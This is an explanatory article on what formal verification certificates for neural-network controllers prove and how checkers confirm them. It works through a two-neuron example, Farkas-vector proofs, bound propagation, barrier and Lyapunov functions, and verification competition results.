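# What formal verification certificates for AI systems establish and how to interpret them

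## What a certificate for a learned controller is

A formal verification certificate is data that a small program can use to confirm a mathematical claim, so that people don't need to trust whoever produced the certificate. For AI systems, the claim is about a trained neural network. An important case is the *learned controller*, a network that takes measurements of a system's state and returns a command, such as a steering angle. The system being controlled is called the *plant*. A proof always represents the plant as a set of equations, even when the engineers have a particular car or aircraft in mind. The controller and plant together form the *closed loop*, in which each one's output feeds into the other over time.

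ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, is the oldest benchmark in the field. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the networks take five measurements of two aircraft (their distance, angles and speeds) and give one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system's designers wrote down properties the networks should have. One is that if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the advisory should not be "clear of conflict".

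That sentence becomes a *specification* once someone puts numbers on "directly ahead" and "moving towards". It then has the form "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where f is the network, P defines a region of inputs, and Q defines the permitted outputs. P contains all the assumptions about the encounter. If an intruder is one degree outside the range that P gives for "directly ahead", the claim does not cover the encounter and remains true whatever the network does.

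### From a trained network to an accepted certificate

The usual route has five steps.

1. A team trains the network and exports it to a standard file format, in most cases ONNX.
2. An engineer writes P and Q as inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs.
3. A *verifier*, a large program built for speed, takes both files and searches for a violation: an input that satisfies P and whose output breaks Q.
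4. If the verifier finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample. If it rules out every such input, its verdict is UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable", and some verifiers also write a *certificate*.
5. A *checker*, a much smaller program, reads the network, the specification and the certificate, and accepts or rejects.

An UNSAT result means that the property holds, because the constraints describe a violation and no input satisfies them. If the checker rejects the certificate in the last step, that is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. The claim may be true even though the certificate is faulty or the checker is too limited to verify it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) explicitly accepts this limitation for a set of checkers that AI agents wrote. They may reject correct certificates, and a rejection establishes nothing either way.

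### Why testing cannot settle the claim

An engineer could instead run the network on many encounters and look for a bad advisory. Each run checks one point, but the claim covers a region with infinitely many. Even if the inputs are restricted to numbers a computer can store, there are usually too many to test. A 32-bit floating-point number can take about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1, so a controller with two such inputs has about 10¹⁸ possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion runs a second would take about 36 years, and a third input would multiply that by another billion. Exhaustive testing is practical only for very coarse inputs, such as those from two 8-bit sensors, which have 65,536 possible pairs.

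Targeted testing does better than blind sampling but can still miss violations. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, starts from some input and moves it step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, includes violations that its designers placed where such a search is unlikely to find them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes SoundnessBench among its benchmarks because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems in advance.

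A verifier computes limits that hold for every input in a region. Where these are too loose, it splits the region or the network's behaviour into cases. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, relative to a stated mathematical model of the network. Relying on an unsound verifier can put a dangerous controller into service. A verifier is *complete* if it can prove every true claim in its class, so an incomplete one leaves some safe controllers without a proof.

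Completeness also guarantees an answer only when there is no time limit. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues include, the leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. Terminology varies between papers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the title "checker completeness" for a proposition that whatever the checker accepts is correct. Most of the field would call that soundness, so it is safer to rely on what a theorem states than on its name.

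### Two answers, and only one that is its own evidence

A counterexample needs no certificate, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. When two tools disagree at VNN-COMP, the annual contest for these tools, the burden of proof lies on the one that claims a violation, and the organisers run its input through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by 10⁻⁴ or less, the tool keeps its points, but its input cannot overturn another tool's UNSAT verdict, because rounding may explain the difference.

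When a verifier reports that no violation exists, it has no input that someone could run through the network to check the verdict. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, knew of no neural network verifier that could prove such a verdict when they added proofs to Marabou, a verifier for networks built from ReLU (the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise). The absence of violations is harder to confirm than a violation because deciding whether one exists in these networks is NP-complete. A violation can be confirmed quickly once found, but no known method can quickly find one or rule them all out in every case. Marabou's certificate is a tree that records the cases it went through, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal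 Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

Such evidence is needed because verifiers are complicated, heavily optimised programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the thirteen tools appear on the organisers' list of incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The winner had one entry, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts mix wrong verdicts with missing files, so they do not give a rate of false UNSAT answers. They probably also miss some false UNSAT verdicts, which come to light only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. The winning tool returned 1,982 UNSAT verdicts in the main track, and the rules did not require a certificate for any of them. Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a longer-term goal. A reader who hears that a verifier has "proved" a network safe should therefore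 ask whether a certificate exists.

### Certifying algorithms

The idea of returning evidence with an answer is much older than neural network verification. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces a *witness* with each output, which is an easily checked proof that no bug has corrupted that output. A bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms, had led Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher to adopt the idea as a design principle.

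Their first example is two-colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and the problem is to decide whether one can colour every point red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also outputs evidence. For yes, this is a colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colours. For no, it is an odd cycle, which is a closed route along an odd number of edges, and the checker confirms that the edges exist, that the route closes, and that its length is odd. An odd cycle rules out a two-colouring because colours must alternate along any route, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

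Getting the witness takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, gives its neighbours the other colour, and continues outwards, recording which neighbour each point got its colour from. If both ends of an edge get the same colour, the program follows the records from each end back to the start. The two paths' lengths are both even or both odd, so their sum is even, and adding the edge makes the total odd.

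To accept the "no", a user must understand that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. Soundness depends only on this fact. The user does not need to know the harder theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. That theorem establishes completeness, because it guarantees that a witness exists for every "no". McConnell and colleagues require not only a simple checker but also that the user be able to see why the witness proves the answer.

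The scheme also applies to verifiers, except that the "input" the certificate covers is now the pair of network and specification, and the "output" is the verdict UNSAT. A single certificate thus covers infinitely many inputs to the network, but only for one network and one specification. If the team retrains the controller, even slightly, it needs a new certificate.

### A two-neuron controller

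A very small controller is enough to show why the evidence for UNSAT takes some work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes its command y as follows:

- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = x2 − x1
- f1 = ReLU(z1) and f2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = 2·f2 − f1

The claim is that y stays below 1.5 for all permitted inputs, so a violation would be a permitted input with y ≥ 1.5. The network comes from Desmartin, Isac and colleagues' *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, which uses it with a different specification.

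Testing the four corners of the input square gives y = 0 at (0, 0), −2 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and −3 at (1, 1). All four values are consistent with the claim, but they don't establish whether it holds at any other point in the square.

The cheapest method that covers all points is to bound each neuron separately. Since x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, z1 lies between 0 and 3, and z2 between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, f1 lies between 0 and 3 and f2 between 0 and 1. The command is largest when f2 is as large and f1 as small as possible, which gives

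y ≤ 2·1 − 0 = 2.

This bound is correct, and it does not settle the claim, because 2 is greater than 1.5. Bounding neurons one by one is a sound method and an incomplete one. (It would have been enough for the specification of Desmartin and colleagues, in which the forbidden outputs lie between 4 and 5.)

The slack comes from combining two extremes that never occur together. The value of f2 is 1 only when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where f1 is also 1, and f1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, where f2 is also 0. A proof that y stays below 1.5 must account for how the two neurons depend on the same inputs. Its certificate must record that reasoning in a form a checker can confirm by arithmetic, which for ReLU networks usually means lists of multipliers called Farkas vectors.

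### Kinds of claim

An upper limit on y is only one of the things a certificate can establish.

| Kind of claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Output bound | For every input in a stated region, the command stays within stated limits. |
| Robustness around one input | Any change to this input below a stated size changes the output by no more than a stated amount. |
| Closed-loop safety | From every permitted starting state, controller and plant together never reach a forbidden state. |
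| Stability | If the closed loop starts close enough to a target state, it stays near that state and settles there. |
| Probability bound | Under stated assumptions about chance disturbances, the closed loop reaches a forbidden state with at most a stated probability. |

Output bounds and robustness concern the network alone. Robustness is also local, so a certificate for one camera image doesn't cover the next. The other three claims need the plant's equations, and a certificate for them is often a function of the state, such as a barrier function, which separates the safe states from the forbidden ones. One benchmark in the 2026 contest, cersyve, combines the plant's equations, the controller and such a function into a single network for each of nine control tasks, so that an ordinary network verifier can check them together. The tool prints UNSAT both for these combined networks and for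 a single camera image, but the verdict means something quite different in each case.

For this reason, the name of the tool doesn't reliably show what someone has proved. In *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean, the claim is a theorem about the function the network computes, and the verifier only supplies bounds and witnesses that help prove it.

### Questions to put to a certificate

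Someone who receives a certificate and has to decide what it is worth can work through these questions in order.

1. Does an independent checker accept the certificate, for this network file and this specification?
2. Does the claim cover the closed loop, or only the network's output? A limit on y does not tell anyone where the vehicle goes.
3. For how long does the claim hold: one step, a fixed period, or unlimited time?
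4. Is the proof constructive, meaning that it can be read as a method for producing every object and every choice it asserts, or does it only establish that a proposition is true?
5. Does that difference matter for this controller, for instance because the vehicle must actually compute an action whose existence the proof asserts?
6. Which programs, files and assumptions must be correct for the checker's acceptance to count?
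7. Does the proof use exact real numbers while the deployed controller rounds?
8. Does the formal statement match the requirement that people care about, and do the equations match the physical system?
9. Which step of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its intended use, does the certificate support, and what other evidence does that step need?

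## Checking a certificate about the network alone

A proof that the two-neuron controller keeps its command below 1.5 must cover every point of the input square. Verifiers can build such a proof from linear arithmetic because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If a neuron's input z is at most 0, its output f is 0 and the neuron is *inactive*. If z is at least 0, f equals z and the neuron is *active*. Once every neuron's phase (active or inactive) is fixed, the network is a single linear function. In the example, z1 is never negative, so only the second neuron changes phase. The command is y = −2·x1 − x2 where that neuron is inactive, and y = x2 − 4·x1 where it is active.

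*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes any ReLU network as a collection of such linear pieces, one for each combination of phases. A network with N neurons has up to 2ᴺ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, too many for a verifier to check one at a time. The verifier therefore fixes a neuron's phase only when it can't settle the question otherwise.

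### From the network to linear constraints

Marabou's encoding, which Desmartin and colleagues describe, gives each neuron three variables: its input z, its output f, and the difference a = f − z. The difference is never negative, because a ReLU never returns less than its input. The two-neuron network becomes five equations:

1. 2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. x2 − x1 − z2 = 0
3. 2·f2 − f1 − y = 0
4. f1 − z1 − a1 = 0
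5. f2 − z2 − a2 = 0

The remaining constraints are bounds on single variables. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The variables f1, f2, a1 and a2 are at least 0, and f2 is at most 1. The violation, y ≥ 1.5, is also a bound.

These constraints leave out one condition on each neuron, which is that at least one of f and a must be 0. Without it, a linear solver can find a false solution, such as x1 = x2 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = 1 and y = 2. All five equations and all the bounds hold, but a real neuron with input 0 returns 0, not 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two branches on the second neuron. One branch adds f2 = 0 and z2 ≤ 0, and the other adds a2 = 0 and z2 ≥ 0. If the solver finds another false solution in a branch, the verifier splits that branch again on a different neuron. A solution that satisfies the condition on every neuron is a counterexample.

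If no branch has a solution, the verdict is UNSAT, and the record of the splits is a *proof tree*. Each internal node records the neuron that was split, and each leaf contains evidence that the linear constraints in its branch cannot all hold.

### Two sums that rule out the violation

In the inactive branch f2 is 0, so y = −f1. A violation there would have to satisfy both y − 1.5 ≥ 0 and f1 ≥ 0. Adding the two left-hand sides gives

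(y − 1.5) + f1 = −f1 − 1.5 + f1 = −1.5.

Both terms are at least 0, so their sum is too. A violation in this branch would therefore imply −1.5 ≥ 0, which is false.

In the active branch f2 = x2 − x1, so y = 2·x2 − 2·x1 − f1. Four facts are enough here: y − 1.5 ≥ 0, f1 − z1 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x2 ≥ 0. The proof uses the third one four times:

(y − 1.5) + (f1 − z1) + 4·x1 + (1 − x2) ≥ 0.

The f1 terms cancel. The x1 terms are −2 from y, −2 from −z1 and +4, which add up to 0. The x2 terms are +2 from y, −1 from −z1 and −1, which also add up to 0. The remaining constants add up to −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so a violation would imply −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false. Neither branch contains a violation, so y stays below 1.5 on the whole square.

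The proof doesn't split on the first neuron because the facts it uses about that neuron, f1 ≥ 0 and f1 ≥ z1, hold in both phases. The same multipliers also prove tighter limits than 1.5. With a limit t, the two sums are −t and 1 − t, which are both negative for every t above 1. At t = 1 the second sum is 0 and there is no contradiction, because the controller returns y = 1 at the corner (0, 1).

### The Farkas lemma

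The Farkas lemma guarantees that sums of this kind exist whenever linear constraints have no solution. Take a system of linear equations p1 = 0, …, pK = 0 and linear inequalities q1 ≥ 0, …, qM ≥ 0. The lemma states that the system has no solution if and only if there are numbers c1, …, cK and non-negative numbers d1, …, dM for which

c1·p1 + … + cK·pK + d1·q1 + … + dM·qM

is a negative constant. The list of multipliers is a *Farkas vector*.

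A checker needs only one direction, that such multipliers rule out a solution. To prove this, suppose such multipliers exist and some point s solves the system. At s every p is 0, so the equations contribute nothing to the sum. Every q is at least 0 there and its multiplier is not negative, so the inequalities contribute at least 0. The sum at s is therefore at least 0. But the sum is a negative constant, so no such s can exist.

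The other direction, that an unsolvable system always has a Farkas vector, is harder to prove. It matters to people who build verifiers because it guarantees that every branch without a linear solution has a certificate. Simplex, the standard algorithm for solving linear constraints, can produce the vector as a by-product.

If the constraints contain only rational numbers, the multipliers can be rational too, and the checker can compute the sum without rounding. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The active branch reaches that limit because its sum uses four inequalities once the equations have eliminated every variable except x1, x2 and f1.

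### What the checker reads

Marabou's leaves are more compact than the sums above. Each leaf stores one multiplier for each equation and none for the bounds, because the checker can compute the bound multipliers itself. The whole certificate for the two-neuron controller is a split and two short lists of multipliers.

| Part of the tree | Content |
|---|---|
| Root | Split on the second neuron |
| Leaf for the inactive branch | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
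| Leaf for the active branch | (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) |

To check the active leaf, the program multiplies the five equations by the five numbers and adds the results, which gives

x2 − 4·x1 + 2·a2 − a1 − y = 0.

It then computes the largest value the left-hand side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. In this branch a2 is 0, so the largest value is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The left-hand side would have to equal 0 but can't exceed −0.5, so the branch has no solution. The inactive leaf uses only the third equation, whose left-hand side can't exceed −1.5.

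If a bug in the verifier changed the last number in the active leaf from −2 to 0, the largest value would come out as 1.5. That doesn't contradict 0, so the checker would reject the certificate.

At the root, the checker confirms that the network contains the ReLU named in the split, calculates the new bounds for both branches itself, and checks each branch. It never runs Simplex, chooses a neuron to split on, or searches for multipliers. A poor choice by the verifier can lengthen the tree but can't make the checker accept a false claim.

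### Why acceptance implies the claim

Desmartin and colleagues prove that if their checker accepts a tree for a given set of equations, bounds and ReLU conditions, then no assignment of real numbers satisfies all of them. The proof is by induction on the tree.

For a leaf, the easy direction of the Farkas lemma is enough. For an internal node, suppose the constraints had a solution. The input z of the split neuron would be either at most 0 or at least 0. In the first case the ReLU condition makes f equal to 0, so the solution also satisfies the inactive branch. In the second case it makes f equal to z, so the solution satisfies the active branch. The checker has accepted both branches, and by the induction hypothesis neither has a solution, so the node has none either. (The step "at most 0 or at least 0" is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but a constructive reading of the proof has to treat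 it with more care.)

This is also why the checker must look up each split in the list of ReLUs. Without the condition f = ReLU(z), an assignment such as z = 3 and f = 5 would belong to neither branch, and the checker could accept a certificate even if there were a violation there. Marabou's trees may also split on a single variable, with x ≤ k in one branch and x ≥ k in the other, which covers every value of x without any further condition.

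The checker and the theorem are both written in Imandra, a combined programming language and theorem prover, so the theorem is about the code that runs rather than a separate description of it. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers, so rounding can't make a slightly positive sum look negative. Desmartin and colleagues needed nearly 200 lines to prove just the easy direction of the Farkas lemma. The theorem starts from the equations that Marabou supplies, so it doesn't cover whether those equations match the network file, which is a question about the trusted base.

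### The price of a verified checker

When Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proof trees on ACAS Xu in 2022, recording the proofs lengthened the verifier's running time by 5.7% on average, and Marabou produced a proof in almost every case. Checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. Their checker was a C++ program that nobody had proved correct.

Desmartin and colleagues compared that program with their Imandra checker on two sets of problems, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the other about a network that steers a robot. The times are averages per problem.

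| Network | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Solving (Marabou) | Checking (C++) | Checking (Imandra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof, so the slower one found no mistakes by Marabou or the C++ program. Its advantage is that a theorem supports its verdict. However, its checking took four to five times as long as solving, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ check. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the causes are exact arithmetic and their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They haven't yet tested this explanation.

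The experiment also favours easy cases. The comparison left out proofs of 5 MB or more, which were 17 of the 293 that Marabou produced for the first network and 33 of the 213 for the second. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off one of Marabou's most useful techniques, because they had not yet proved that their checker handles it soundly.

### Lemmas and the size of proofs

The technique they switched off derives tighter bounds from the ReLU conditions, which can make a split unnecessary. In the two-neuron example, the third equation gives 2·f2 = y + f1. In a violation, y is at least 1.5 and f1 is at least 0, so f2 is at least 0.75. An inactive neuron returns 0, so the second neuron must be active. The verifier can record this as a *lemma* and go directly to the active branch, which leaves a tree with a single leaf.

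A Farkas vector can prove the linear part of such a lemma, f2 ≥ 0.75, but the step from that bound to "active" depends on how a ReLU behaves. A lemma in a Marabou proof therefore consists of a vector and a rule about ReLUs, and checking it requires support for that rule and assurance that the rule is sound. The C++ checker supports these rules. The Imandra checker has code for them, but its soundness theorem doesn't cover that code yet.

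Lemmas shorten the search but lengthen the proof. Every vector, whether in a leaf or a lemma, has one number per equation. Marabou's encoding has two equations for each hidden neuron and one for each output. For ACAS Xu that is 605 numbers per vector, so a tree with a thousand leaves holds about 600,000 numbers, not counting lemmas. Verifiers also record lemmas as they find them, before it is clear which ones the finished proof will use.

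*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that removes unnecessary lemmas. The algorithm starts at a leaf, computes the sum that the leaf's vector produces, and notes which bounds the sum uses. It keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, then examines those lemmas' vectors in the same way. In the example, the sum for the active leaf uses the upper bound of a2, which is 0 only because of the lemma, so the algorithm keeps the lemma. It would remove a lemma about the upper bound of f1, since f1 doesn't appear in the sum. A second stage looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need.

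Across several benchmarks, the best version of the algorithm reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and average checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Because the algorithm runs each time the verifier closes a leaf, unused lemmas don't accumulate in memory. However, it doesn't reduce the number of leaves, which can grow exponentially.

A verifier can also avoid repeating work between branches. If the contradiction in one leaf depends on only three of the phases on its path, those three phases can't occur together anywhere in the tree. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that a verifier may reuse such a contradiction as a rule in other branches, but it only outlines the experiments that would show how much work this saves.

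The size of a proof also depends on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, a tool behind one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose phase varies over the input region. The claim is equally true of both versions but harder to prove for the rewritten one.

### Certificates from bound propagation

Many fast verifiers begin with *bound propagation* rather than equations and splits. This method goes through the network layer by layer and calculates limits for each neuron from the limits on the previous layer. The simplest form keeps an interval for each neuron. For the two-neuron controller, this gave only y ≤ 2.

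CROWN, a family of tighter methods, keeps each limit as a linear function instead of a number. Suppose a neuron's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU then lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so

f ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

It also lies on or above the line α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example z2 lies between −1 and 1, which gives f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2, and f1 equals z1 because z1 is never negative. Therefore

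y = 2·f2 − f1 ≤ (z2 + 1) − z1 = 1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1.

This proves the claim without any split. It works because the limits are combined while they are still functions of x1 and x2, so the two x2 terms can cancel. The line also excludes the false solution from the start of the section, in which z2 was 0 and f2 was 1, because it allows f2 to be at most 0.5 there. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up, so a verifier has to split as well. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, combines splitting with linear bounds whose slopes it adjusts for each problem.

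This kind of certificate lists intervals, linear bounds and slopes, and the checker has to confirm the intervals before it relies on the linear bounds. If a faulty certificate gave 0.5 as the upper limit for z2, the linear bound would limit f2 to at most 2/3 when z2 is 1, but the neuron actually returns 1 for that input.

*TorchLean* checks such certificates by replaying them inside Lean. The soundness argument is by induction over the network's operations. Each operation's rule must guarantee that if the inputs lie within their stated limits, the output lies within the limits the rule computes. The limits on the final output then hold as well. The replay does more work than a Farkas check because it repeats all the bound calculations. It avoids only the search for good slopes and, where the certificate contains splits, for good phases.

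*TorchLean* reports results for 30 robustness problems about networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

| Who computed the bounds | Method | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, checked | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean, checked | Linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean, checked | Linear bounds with adjusted slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External program on a CPU, unchecked | Linear bounds with adjusted slopes | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
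| External program on a GPU, unchecked | Linear bounds with adjusted slopes | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external program may be right about all 13, but for at least seven the only evidence is its own output, since its bounds become *TorchLean* results only after Lean has replayed them. Much of the difference probably comes from the search for slopes, because *TorchLean* doesn't yet include the full optimisation that α,β-CROWN performs.

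These checks also establish less than the Imandra checker's. *TorchLean* ran the replays in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is fast, but Lean's core can't reason about it. The six results therefore depend on an assumption about rounding that exact arithmetic would make unnecessary.

### What the contest results leave unchecked

In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN finished ahead of vibecheck and PyRAT, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck's developers, who created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, describe it as "vibe-coded". Someone who receives an UNSAT verdict from such a program might reasonably ask how closely anyone has read its code. They would not need to know this if an independent checker had confirmed a certificate for the verdict.

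Some UNSAT verdicts in the contest could never come with a certificate of the kinds described here. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs and uses optimisation to look for the most extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it reports UNSAT. Its developer states that these answers are "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a more extreme output. NNV, which came fifth, includes one method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

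The contest has standard file formats for networks, specifications and counterexamples, but not for proofs of UNSAT, so the recipient of a proof still needs a checker that matches the tool that produced it. A Marabou proof tree and a list of CROWN bounds, for example, require different programs. The specification format improved in 2026 with VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and shared parsers. Under the previous version, each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted.

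The control networks in the contest are among its smallest. A benchmark on the stability of learned controllers uses a network with 275 parameters, the cersyve networks have between 1,000 and 4,000, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. VGGNet16, an image classifier, has 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, only about twice as many as the larger network in the Imandra experiment, though the number of splits affects proof size more than the number of neurons does. For a controller that reads a few measurements, it is therefore reasonable to ask the supplier for a certificate that a verified checker can accept. A controller that works directly from camera images is much less like the networks in the Imandra experiment.

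## Certifying the controller together with the system it steers

A certificate about a network alone limits the command for given measurements. In use, the command moves the plant, and the controller then reads the plant's new state as its next input. Consider a vehicle whose only measurement, x, is its distance in metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the vehicle moves by half the command u:

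next x = x + 0.5·u.

The vehicle is safe while |x| ≤ 2. Suppose one controller returns u = −x and another returns u = x. Both keep the command between −2 and 2 in every safe state, so a verifier would certify the same output bound for both. Starting from x = 1, the first controller brings the vehicle to 0.5, then 0.25, and closer to the centre with every step. The second takes it to 1.5 and then to 2.25, which is outside the safe set. The output bound was proved only for states inside a region that excludes 2.25, so the certificate no longer limits the command there.

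A verifier can check more steps by joining several copies of the controller and the plant's equations into one large network. Ten copies cover ten steps, but the problem gets harder with every copy, and the result doesn't cover the eleventh step. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a condition that they can check for a single step and that carries over from each step to the next.

### Invariants and barrier functions

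The state F(x, d) follows x when the controller gives its command and a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind, acts on the plant. The specification gives the range of values d can take. A set S of states is *invariant* if F(x, d) is in S for every x in S and every permitted d. If an invariant set S contains all the starting states and no forbidden state, the closed loop is safe forever, because it starts in S and every step keeps it there.

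A *barrier function* B describes such a set by giving each state a number. In discrete time, where the system moves in steps, it must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) < 0 for every forbidden state x.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(F(x, d)) ≥ 0 for every permitted d.

The third condition makes the set of states with B(x) ≥ 0 invariant. The first puts the starting states inside it and the second keeps the forbidden states out, so safety follows by the argument above. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls conditions of this kind a *proof rule*, meaning that the property holds if some function satisfies them. If a particular function violates the conditions, it is not a certificate, but the property may still hold.

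In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition concerns a rate of change. If the closed loop moves according to ẋ = f(x), where f already includes the controller's command, then B changes at the rate ∇B(x)·f(x) along the system's path. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require

∇B(x)·f(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0,

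where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches 0.

The proof is short if α(b) = k·b for some positive number k and the system starts where B is positive. Let b(t) be the value of B at time t. As long as b is not negative, its rate of change is at least −k·b(t), so e^(kt)·b(t) never decreases. Therefore b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−kt), which is positive at every time t. Since b can't reach 0, it can't become negative. (A start with B exactly 0 needs the inequality to hold a little way outside the set as well.)

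The argument can fail with other choices of α. Suppose a system moves right at constant speed, ẋ = 1, and every positive x is forbidden. Let B(x) = −x³ and α(b) = 3·b^(2/3). For x ≤ 0, the rate of change of B is −3x² and α(B(x)) is 3x², so their sum is 0 and the inequality holds. But a system that starts at −1 reaches 0 after one second and then enters the forbidden region. Requiring α to be a straight line excludes this example, and so does requiring ∇B to be non-zero wherever B is 0. Henzinger and colleagues' conditions need a further requirement of this kind. A recipient checking a continuous-time barrier certificate should look for one in the theorem the supplier cites.

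### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that the system avoids forbidden states, but the system could still wander inside the safe set forever. To prove that it settles at a target state x*, engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V, which Abate compares to stored energy. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system reaches the target.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for an invariant set S that contains the target. If V meets these conditions on S, every path that starts in S converges to x*. S is therefore part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states whose paths converge to x*. The usual proof also assumes that V and the motion are continuous and that S is closed and bounded. V keeps falling but can't go below 0, so it approaches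 some limit. If that limit were positive, the system would remain in a part of S where V falls at or above some fixed rate, and V would eventually become negative, so the limit must be 0.

| Function | Condition in discrete time | Condition in continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(F(x, d)) ≥ 0 | ∇B(x)·f(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0 |
| Lyapunov function V | V(F(x)) < V(x) except at the target | ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 except at the target |

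The theorem requires S to be invariant, and V can be used to define such a set. If V decreases throughout a region, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set, provided that this set lies well inside the region. If the set also contains no forbidden state, then B(x) = c − V(x) describes a safe invariant set, so V can be used to establish both stability and safety.

### A worked example with a disturbance

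Now add a disturbance to the vehicle, so that

next x = x + 0.5·u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1.

The controller u = −x is a network with two ReLU neurons, u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). For any x, one neuron outputs 0 and the other determines the command. Substituting the command into the system's equation gives next x = 0.5·x + d.

Suppose the vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 1. Then after one step

|0.5·x + d| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6,

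which is less than 1. The set |x| ≤ 1 is therefore invariant, it contains the starting states, and it lies inside the safe set |x| ≤ 2. The vehicle stays safe for unlimited time. As a barrier function one can take B(x) = 1 − |x|, which is at least 0.4 after every step.

A checker can confirm this with the same kind of sum that proved the limit on the two-neuron controller. In both phases u equals −x, so a step to 1 or beyond would mean 0.5·x + d − 1 ≥ 0. Adding two facts about the permitted values gives

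(0.5·x + d − 1) + 0.5·(1 − x) + (0.1 − d) = −0.4.

All three terms would have to be at least 0, so no such step exists. The same argument with the signs reversed covers steps to −1 or below.

The sum works because it uses how u depends on x. A certificate that only gave |u| ≤ 1 would limit the next state to 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, which is too loose to show that |x| ≤ 1 is invariant. This is why the cersyve benchmark combines the plant and the controller in one network.

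The proof also depends on the limit for d. If |d| can be as large as D, the next state can be as large as 0.5 + D, which exceeds 1 when D is greater than 0.5. For instance, with x = 1 and d = 0.6, the vehicle moves to 1.1 and leaves the supposedly invariant set. The controller and the plant's equations haven't changed, but the certificate no longer proves that the vehicle stays in the set. The disturbance limit is therefore part of the claim, and "the controller is safe" is incomplete without it.

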